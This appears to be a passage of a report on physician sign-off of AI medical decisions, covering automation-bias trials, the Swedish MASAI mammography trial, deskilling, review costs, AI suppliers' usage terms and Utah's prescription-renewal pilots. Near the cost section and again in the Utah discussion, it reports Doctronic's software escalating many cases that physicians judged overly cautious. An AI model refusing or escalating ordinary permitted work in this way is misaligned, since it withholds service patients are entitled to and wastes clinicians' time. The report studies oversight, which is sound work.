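Review reduces errors only when the software's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which for this reviewer is just under 2%. Below that, she adds more errors than she removes, and catching more of the software's errors barely helps. If she caught 90% of them but still spoiled 1% of the correct outputs, software with a 1% error rate would end up at 1.09%. Reducing her mistaken overrides would help more. If she spoiled only 0.1% of correct outputs, she would improve any software that errs more than about 0.2% of the time, even if she caught only half of its errors.

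Spoiling correct outputs is a real risk, as g-AMIE's overseers showed when their edits made its notes diagnostically worse more often than better.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is the severity of errors. If the software errs 1% of the time, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and adds 99. Her review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects would have been, on average, more than about twice as harmful as those she adds. If the software errs only 0.1% of the time, she corrects 5 errors and adds about 100, so the errors she corrects would have to be more than 20 times as harmful, which is quite plausible for some drugs.

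An average catch rate does not show which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose that of 100 drafts with errors, 90 contain clumsy instructions and 10 contain dangerous doses. A physician who fixes 50 of the instructions and none of the doses has a catch rate of 50% but has done little to improve patient safety.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer who notices an error will correct it. But a physician may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis and then replace it with another wrong one.

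It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, although both depend on what the AI shows her. A reviewer who has seen 500 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully, so better software could lower her catch rate. Researchers have measured how AI advice affects doctors' judgment by deliberately making some of the advice wrong.

### Trials with wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors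 into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the drop on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, though nobody had told them to rely on it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

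The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulation, with 223 health professionals, that did include a comparison with unaided work. Wrong AI recommendations reduced the participants' accuracy to well below what they achieved on their own.

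Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all experience levels gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

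The suggestions had an error rate of 30%. Applying the formula to these figures, review by the most experienced radiologists would have lowered the rate to about 29%, while review by the least experienced would have raised it to about 38%. Real breast-screening software errs far less often than the suggestions did, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The experiment therefore shows that they are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

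An AI can also mislead a reviewer by flagging nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, but 39% with the AI prompts. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. But the result matters for sign-off because an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

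Doctors defer to people much as they defer to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. A physician who co-signs an assistant's prescriptions may therefore be no more alert than one who approves prescriptions from software, and a fair test of AI review would compare the two.

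Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring, though narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But they may have paid it little attention, and the result doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

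### When the AI is better than the doctor

Reviewers who are less accurate than the software are usually wrong when they disagree with it.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

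That result fitted a wider pattern in research from before the current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. These losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did better at creating content. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone.

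Later models have improved a good deal, which makes the second case more common. The EDPS lists the belief that a human and a machine always work better together among the flawed assumptions behind oversight rules. It warns that a badly designed combination may keep the weaknesses of both, such as a person's slowness and a program's rigidity.

Sánchez suggests that how well doctors review AI advice depends largely on how easily they can check it. A doctor can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis proposed in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis herself. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, but it would explain why AI has helped doctors find polyps and tumours in large randomised trials while Goh and colleagues saw no clear benefit. It also suggests that a reviewer will be more useful for checking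 a drug's dose against a kidney test than for judging a long treatment plan.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which the software decided how many radiologists read each mammogram.

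In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they looked at the images first without these marks and then with them.

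The table gives the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It leaves out 306 whose mammograms the software could not score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women accounted for 85% of the cancers, so the second reader's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. Over the whole trial, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 against 109,692), according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). They still found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0.

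Screening that finds more cancers could still miss some important ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result rules out the increase that the researchers had feared from using fewer readers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

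Most designers try to protect reviewers from automation bias, but Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to look harder at a mammogram that scored 10 and to be slower to suspect cancer in one that scored 2. This would raise *d* in the formula where most of the cancers are and lower *f* elsewhere. The trial can't separate this effect from the effects of the marks or the second reader.

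The study has other limits. All the readings took place at one centre, with one brand of scanner and one AI system, and most of the radiologists had years of experience. The researchers did not measure deaths. The AI group also had more in situ cancers than the comparison group (68 against 45). These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and some never would, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

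The trial is good evidence for moving reviewers' attention to risky cases, but it did not test removing reviewers altogether, because every woman still had a human reader. Among the women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists made more than 30,000 readings to find six cancers. A health service short of radiologists might ask whether they could use that time better, but dropping those readings could mean missing such cancers.

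### Loss of skill

A reviewer can correct an AI only if she could do at least part of the work herself. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software, and doctors who stop practising a skill may lose it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those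 done without AI in the three months after.

In colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they began using AI and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, that loss happened within months.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not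 report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal and find fewer when they hurry, regardless of skill.

Deskilling looks less certain given the results of examinations *with* AI. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that these found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period. That is lower than the doctors' rate without AI before the software was introduced, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed.

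*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer Japanese study, found no decline. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others showed no significant change. A study of one centre can't settle the question either, and the staff there may have been unusually keen.

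The risk could be greater for a physician who approves AI drafts all day. The Polish and Japanese doctors still did the whole examination themselves, often without AI. A physician who reviews prescription renewals may go months without interviewing a patient or writing a plan from scratch. If the share of errors she caught fell from 50% to 40%, the final error rate for software that errs 10% of the time would rise from 5.9% to 6.9%, and her employer would see only that she agreed with the software slightly more often. Giving her some cases without the AI's draft would keep her in practice.

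### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that weak review does more damage than the errors it misses. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if people review the most serious decisions.

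Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume an ability people mostly lack, since most research suggests that they can't reliably oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Green also argues that requiring a human check creates "a false sense of security" by making the algorithm look acceptable even if the check doesn't work. An agency can then adopt a faulty tool that the public might otherwise have refused, and when the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who clicked "approve".

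The EDPS describes a British case from 2020, in which the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, supports Green in another way. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been free to ignore the alerts, but a doctor sees one patient at a time and can't tell from a single false or missing alert how the program performs across a hospital, so careful review of individual cases could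 not have replaced the evaluation.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Green prefers this to banning such algorithms or letting them decide alone.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to prove than the one about human ability because it depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. Some agencies might have dropped a bad algorithm, while others might have used it with no human check. Green's remedy also suits public bodies better than companies. A start-up that renews prescriptions has no electorate to consult, although a regulator could demand the same evidence before letting the service open.

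MASAI partly counters the claim that people can't oversee AI. It also provides the kind of evidence Green asks for, because the researchers tested how radiologists performed with this software rather than assuming that a human reader would make it safe. Few services that advertise a doctor's review have done similar tests.

### Can design raise the catch rate?

Better interfaces have the most direct experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial set up much like that of Qazi and colleagues. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each case. The researchers calculated these ratings from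 three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't show which of the cues produced it. If all three models make the same mistake, the traffic light will be green for a wrong answer, and the physician may check that answer less than she would have without the light.

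Explanations have a more mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats with physicians reading radiology cases and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped them correct the model's errors. Sánchez is more sceptical, because a program can produce a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, which may increase trust in both right and wrong outputs. An explanation probably helps most when it names something the reviewer can look up, such as a date or a test result.

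Training alone seems to be the weakest remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed wrong advice, but there was no untrained comparison group, so it is unknown how much worse they might have done without training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites recent studies in which doctors may have gained more from a language model after training in its use. Practice on the mistakes a particular system makes may matter more than general lessons about AI.

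A company can plant errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate, and the same errors could raise that rate by giving her practice. If the software errs 1% of the time, a reviewer sees one mistake per 100 cases on average. If the company adds two planted errors for every 100 real cases, she sees about three, and she can find out straight afterwards which ones she missed. The extra cases take her about 2% more time. A trial would need to test whether this keeps reviewers alert for months, since Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure automation bias, not to reduce it.

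Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer only partly helps. In the 2026 study of false reliance, physicians answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first therefore works better if someone or something other than the first reviewer settles the disagreement.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI scored it separately. If the score passed a set threshold, the case went to a conference where radiologists decided together, even if neither reader had found anything suspicious. This worked better than ordinary double reading, but every mammogram still needed two radiologists, so it did not save readers' time as MASAI's approach did.

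## How does sign-off limit fully automated businesses?

Software can handle another case at very little cost, but human review costs about as much for the thousandth case as for the first. A business that needs sign-off therefore can't add customers much faster than staff, as software companies usually do.

### The cost of one case

The cost of handling a case depends mainly on how much of a reviewer's time it takes:

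Cost per case = AI cost + share reviewed × minutes per review × reviewer cost per minute

Dinsmore reported that Doctronic's renewal service charged patients $4 per renewal when it opened in Utah. If a physician takes two minutes to review a renewal and costs the company $3 a minute, each review costs $6. The assumed rate equals $180 an hour, which has to cover the physician's pay, insurance and idle time. It is at least plausible, because the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit would buy 13 minutes with a physician at that rate.

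The review then costs $6, which is $2 more than the patient pays, and the company must also pay for the software, the identity check and the pharmacy records. Even if those were free, the patient's $4 would cover only 80 seconds of the physician's time, and a careful four-minute check would cost $12. Auditing a 10% sample instead would cost $0.60 per case.

Besides doing audits, people must handle the cases that the software escalates. In the first five months of the pilot, Doctronic's AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. We assume that a physician needs five minutes for each of these, since they are harder. The table excludes the cost of the AI.

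| Arrangement | Physician's time per request | What remains of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every renewal, no escalations | $6.00 | −$2.00 |
| Audit 10%, no escalations | $0.60 | $3.40 |
| Approve every renewal, 28% of requests escalated | $8.52 | −$4.52 |
| Audit 10% of renewals, 28% of requests escalated | $4.63 | −$0.63 |
| Audit 10% of renewals, 19.3% of requests escalated | $3.38 | $0.62 |

On these assumptions, the company would have to escalate fewer cases as well as end sign-off to make a $4 renewal profitable. Physicians judged 31% of the pilot's escalations overly cautious, and without those the escalation rate would fall from 28% to 19.3%, as in the last row. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But cutting the escalation rate by one percentage point saves about 14 cents per request even if the affected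 patients needed a physician, so the company has a financial reason to approve renewals that a physician should review.

The $4 fee no longer applies. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), a company page updated in July, describes renewals as "currently free", so patients pay nothing toward the cost of review. A company can afford this during a short trial, since two-minute reviews for 250 patients cost $1,500. Reviewing 4,000 renewals a day would cost $24,000 a day.

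### How many cases a reviewer can handle

A reviewer who spends two minutes per case and six hours a day on reviews can handle 180 cases a day. A service with 4,000 requests a day therefore needs about 22 reviewers, or about 45 if each case takes four minutes.

The service must employ more reviewers than it needs on any one day, because patients send requests every day and reviewers take weekends and holidays. If each works 220 days a year, the service needs about 37 reviewers for its 1.46 million annual requests. They would cost about $8.8 million a year, while a $4 fee per request would bring in $5.8 million. If reviewers checked only 10% of requests and none were escalated, four people could do the work. Oskowitz expects this kind of saving. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he imagines AI taking over enough routine tasks for doctors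 to manage thousands more patients than they can today.

Reviewers also need some slack, or patients wait. For a single reviewer, if requests arrive at random and some cases take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

Average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

If each review takes two minutes, patients wait an average of two minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time. The average wait rises to eight minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and to 38 minutes at 95%. A large pool of reviewers can stay busier without long waits, because each patient goes to the first reviewer available. But even a pool can't catch up if it has no spare time. With 22 reviewers, the pool would finish 3,960 of the day's 4,000 cases, leaving 40 for the next morning.

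Overnight physician review costs small services more per request. Suppose 5% of requests arrive during an eight-hour night. A service with 400 requests a day gets 20 at night, which is 40 minutes of work, but it must pay a physician $1,440 for the whole night, or $72 per review. A service ten times as large pays the same $1,440 for 200 reviews, or $7.20 each. The small service could instead make patients wait until morning, which does little harm if they still have a few tablets left.

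Licensing divides the work further. A US physician generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. If the 4,000 requests came from all 50 states in proportion to population, about seven a day would come from Wyoming, which is 14 minutes of work. That is too little for a full-time reviewer, so a company needs physicians who hold licences in many states. An interstate compact speeds up applications, but the doctor still has to obtain and renew a licence for each state. A company that removed the reviewer would need every state's permission for the software before it could operate nationally.

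### Who may own a practice, and what insurers pay for

Many US states have rules against the "corporate practice of medicine", which stop companies owned by people without a medical licence from practising medicine or controlling doctors' clinical decisions. California's version is strict. The law firm Epstein Becker Green connects it with the state's ban on AI products that imply they hold a licence, because both reserve clinical decisions for licensed professionals.

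Start-ups usually deal with these rules by setting up two organisations. Physicians own a medical practice that employs the reviewers, and the start-up supplies the practice with software, marketing and administration for a fee. This arrangement adds legal and accounting costs, and it limits how far the start-up can reduce the cost of review. The start-up can give physicians software that helps them review faster. But if it orders them to spend no more than a minute on each renewal, or penalises them for refusing too many, it may be directing their clinical judgment.

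Full automation may not solve this problem. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, rather than as a device that needs FDA authorisation. If they are right, a company that runs such software in a strict state may itself be practising medicine without a licence; otherwise, it may need the FDA's permission.

Health insurers add another constraint because they pay mostly for work that clinicians do. Patients would have to pay any fee for Doctronic's AI renewal themselves, while insurance can cover a $39 video visit with one of the company's physicians. Doctronic could therefore find it easier to get paid for a whole consultation than for two minutes of sign-off. If one request in ten led to a paid visit, visits would bring in $3.90 per request, almost as much as the original renewal fee. But a ten-minute visit would cost $30 at the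 assumed rate, leaving a profit of only $0.90 per request.

Insurers can make exceptions, as Medicare does by paying for autonomous diabetic eye screening under a separate billing code. Dinsmore notes that the US health department has also asked how payment rules could speed up the adoption of clinical AI. If insurers paid a fixed sum for each patient whose blood pressure stayed under control, a company would keep whatever it saved on review but would lose money when careless renewals led to worse results.

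### What AI suppliers require

Most start-ups build on a larger company's model and have to follow that company's terms of use. A state can waive its own law, but the waiver does not change the start-up's contract with that company.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, comes closest to the definition of sign-off. Under the policy, a "qualified person must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have suitable training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The rule covers medical, legal, financial, credit, insurance, housing and employment decisions, among others.

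The policy excludes general information, such as how a drug works, and help with understanding a diagnosis that a professional has already given. It also excludes carrying out a decision that a person has already made. The operator of a prescription renewal service could argue that it only continues the original doctor's decision. That argument is weak if the software checks for new side effects and then determines whether the patient should stay on the drug.

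Some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person need no review, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. Partial approvals still need review, and so do loan approvals, because the list of favourable decisions does not include credit. British data protection law lets a lender grant or refuse most loans by software alone, but a British lender that used Anthropic's model for this would still need a qualified person to review each decision.

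Anthropic's previous usage policy, announced in *Usage policy update*, applied the sign-off rule only to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such limit, so the rule also applies to an insurer that uses the model internally to decide a claim.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A company could argue that a doctor who writes the software's protocol but reads none of its individual answers has "appropriate involvement". The second prohibition is harder to avoid for a prescription renewal, because that is an action with medical consequences, but it does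 not specify when the review must happen or whether reviewing a sample is enough. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as healthcare, finance, law and insurance, but it does not require a licensed supervisor or approval of each case. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) matters more to developers who want to build a medical service. The version that took effect in May 2024 forbids using Google's service "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice", or in ways that need a medical device regulator's approval, even if a physician signs off.

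| Terms | What needs a person | Who the person must be | When she must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-risk recommendations, with exceptions for some favourable decisions | Someone qualified, with a licence where the law requires it | Before delivery or action |
| OpenAI | Tailored advice that requires a licence; high-stakes actions | A licensed professional for the advice; unspecified for the actions | Unspecified |
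| Google, general policy | Automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Google, Gemini API terms of May 2024 | Does not apply, since the terms ban clinical use altogether | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A supplier can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, which would close a start-up that has no other model ready. But the supplier mostly sees the requests sent to its model, so it can't easily tell whether a physician read the answer for four minutes or clicked "approve" after two seconds. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for suppliers to shift liability to users, which would give suppliers a reason to write strict terms even if they rarely checked compliance. A company can also avoid the three suppliers' terms by running a downloadable model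 on its own servers, though the model's licence may set conditions.

### How companies adapt

Private companies rarely publish their profit margins, so the evidence on how businesses cope with sign-off is mostly about prices and funding.

Some automated businesses sell to professionals, whose own staff do the reviewing. Forus sells AI agents that help medical practices get patients access to specialty drugs. *Forus Triples Raises $150M to Put AI Agents in Every Medical Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million at a $3 billion valuation. Google's developer terms ban clinical use, but in November 2026 the company announced a separate product for hospitals and insurers, described in *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (Kurian, 2026). *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product links records, billing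 and insurance systems, and that its first customers include the hospital groups Northwell and HCA. The customer bears the cost of sign-off through the clinicians it already employs, so the supplier can keep the economics of a software company.

A business that only provides information avoids the cost of sign-off. ChatGPT kept answering medical and legal questions after OpenAI introduced its wording on licensed advice in 2025, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, though many users had thought it would stop. ChatGPT can tell a patient what a high potassium level means, but it can't send her prescription to a pharmacy. An information service can be free or cheap because nobody reads its answers before users do. But it forgoes the work that only a licensed person may do, which patients and insurers already pay for.

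Legion Health chose to run a clinic. It has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas and raised another $17 million to expand to more states, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026). A clinic can charge for appointments, and its clinicians are less likely to sit idle because they can also handle escalations. But its costs rise with the number of patients. At the assumed $6 per review, the whole $17 million would pay for about 2.8 million sign-offs.

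Doctronic offers a free chatbot and charges users $39 for a new consultation with a physician. This takes longer than checking a draft, but patients know how to value a consultation.

Doctronic and Legion have also sought waivers. Utah lets each company move to lighter checks after a period of sign-off, and Legion planned to start its pilot by the end of 2026. Doctronic's price has so far fallen from $4 to nothing while physicians were still reviewing every case, so savings from automation can't explain the drop. The company may be absorbing the cost to attract users and collect evidence. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told IT Brief UK that he expected the cost structure to change as volumes grew and as insurers or subscriptions covered more of the expense.

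### Protection for incumbents or a selling point?

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that opposition comes mainly from economic fears among doctors and other health workers. Many state bills to license medical AI follow the institute's template. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the AI software company Palantir, so people on both sides of the argument have money at stake.

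Doctors' objections to Utah's pilot were at least partly about safety. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, pointed to blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. In response to safety concerns, the pilot dropped several drugs from its list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The state would have had little reason to do that if the critics had only been defending their income. But Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, thinks the software has been too cautious and has sent doctors many uncontroversial cases.

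A sign-off rule can protect established firms whatever its supporters' motives. It favours any organisation that already has clinicians, licences and night cover, including large AI companies. In the example above, a night-time review cost the small service ten times as much as it cost the large one. The exceptions that suppliers make for chosen partners probably help established firms too, since a start-up has less to offer in a negotiation. Legislators could reduce this effect and keep the safety benefit by letting small services share a pool of independent reviewers.

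The claim that sign-off is a selling point also has some support. Before California's law on implied licences passed, Epstein Becker Green argued that companies could use it to gain trust and a market advantage. A firm with real professional oversight can advertise it, and rivals without it can't legally make the same claim. But the studies by Edwards, Reis and their colleagues suggested that a doctor's review may attract customers mainly when they can compare the service with one that lacks it.

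Trust in one service can also depend on how others behave. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks companies whose technology gets ahead of the evidence may gain at first but risk "compromising public trust and fueling backlash". If an unreviewed service injured a patient, customers might leave careful companies too. Each company would pay for all of its own reviewers but share the resulting public trust with its competitors, so it might buy less review than would be best for the industry as a whole.

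Doctronic's sales don't show whether patients value physician review enough to pay for it. Pavelle says repeat use of the renewal service is "off the charts", but physicians were reviewing the renewals, and patients may have come back for the speed or the price rather than the review. A better test would offer the same renewal at $4 without sign-off and at $10 with it, once regulators considered both safe enough. The share of patients who paid the extra $6 would show how many think the review is worth that much.

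Until someone runs such a test, the price of the service is the best guide to which claim applies. A two-minute sign-off costs about 15% of the price of a $39 service, and a company could reasonably absorb that cost or advertise the sign-off. For a $4 renewal, the same sign-off costs 150% of the price, and the companies best able to pay for it are those that already employ the doctors.

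## When can case-by-case approval end?

A company that charges $4 for a prescription renewal can't pay a physician to approve every one, so its business depends on a regulator letting it end case-by-case approval. Utah has agreed to let Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health try to do so in stages. In each pilot, physicians approve every prescription at first, then review every decision after the fact, and finally check only a sample. It is hard to decide how much evidence a company needs before it moves to a lighter check.

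### How the sandbox waives rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains how a company applies. The company first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If the Office wants to go further, the company writes a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, and outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health expertise assess the risks. The Office also red-teams the product by deliberately trying to make it fail. The Office and the company then negotiate the relief, which may be an exemption, a cap on penalties, or a period such as 30 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

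Doctronic received an exemption through an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Its software may authorise prescription renewals, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The Division also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, even if the physician never dealt with the patient. Federal law still applies, and either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

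Doctronic's 12-month pilot period began when the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the service didn't open until January 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the start of Nolla's 12 months as the date customers can first use its service. A company that wants to continue after its pilot can ask the state to change the law.

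### The stages for each company

Doctronic's signed agreement requires a physician's approval for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with one count for the whole service. Some early press reports instead applied the number to each class of drug. The company's drug list has at least nine classes, so that would have meant at least 2,250 patients.

The difference matters most for less common drugs. If one of the 191 drugs on the list accounts for one in 500 renewals, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients asks for it, and about an 8% chance that none of the first 1,250 does. Physicians could approve hundreds of sound renewals for high blood pressure and learn nothing about how the software handles a drug for Parkinson's disease.

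Even after reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must show consistent safety before case-by-case approval can end, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no threshold for any measure. Doctronic was still in the approval phase in August 2026. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients in the following phase, although Fierce Healthcare described that phase as a check on 10% of cases.

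The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's software to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review after release. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. The software may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

Nolla's software can start a treatment as well as continue one. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it issues first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Starting a treatment is harder than renewing one because it requires a diagnosis. But the wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than the wrong heart drug, so a shorter period of case-by-case approval may be reasonable.

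| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew 191 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Issue first prescriptions for acne |
| Physician approves each case | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
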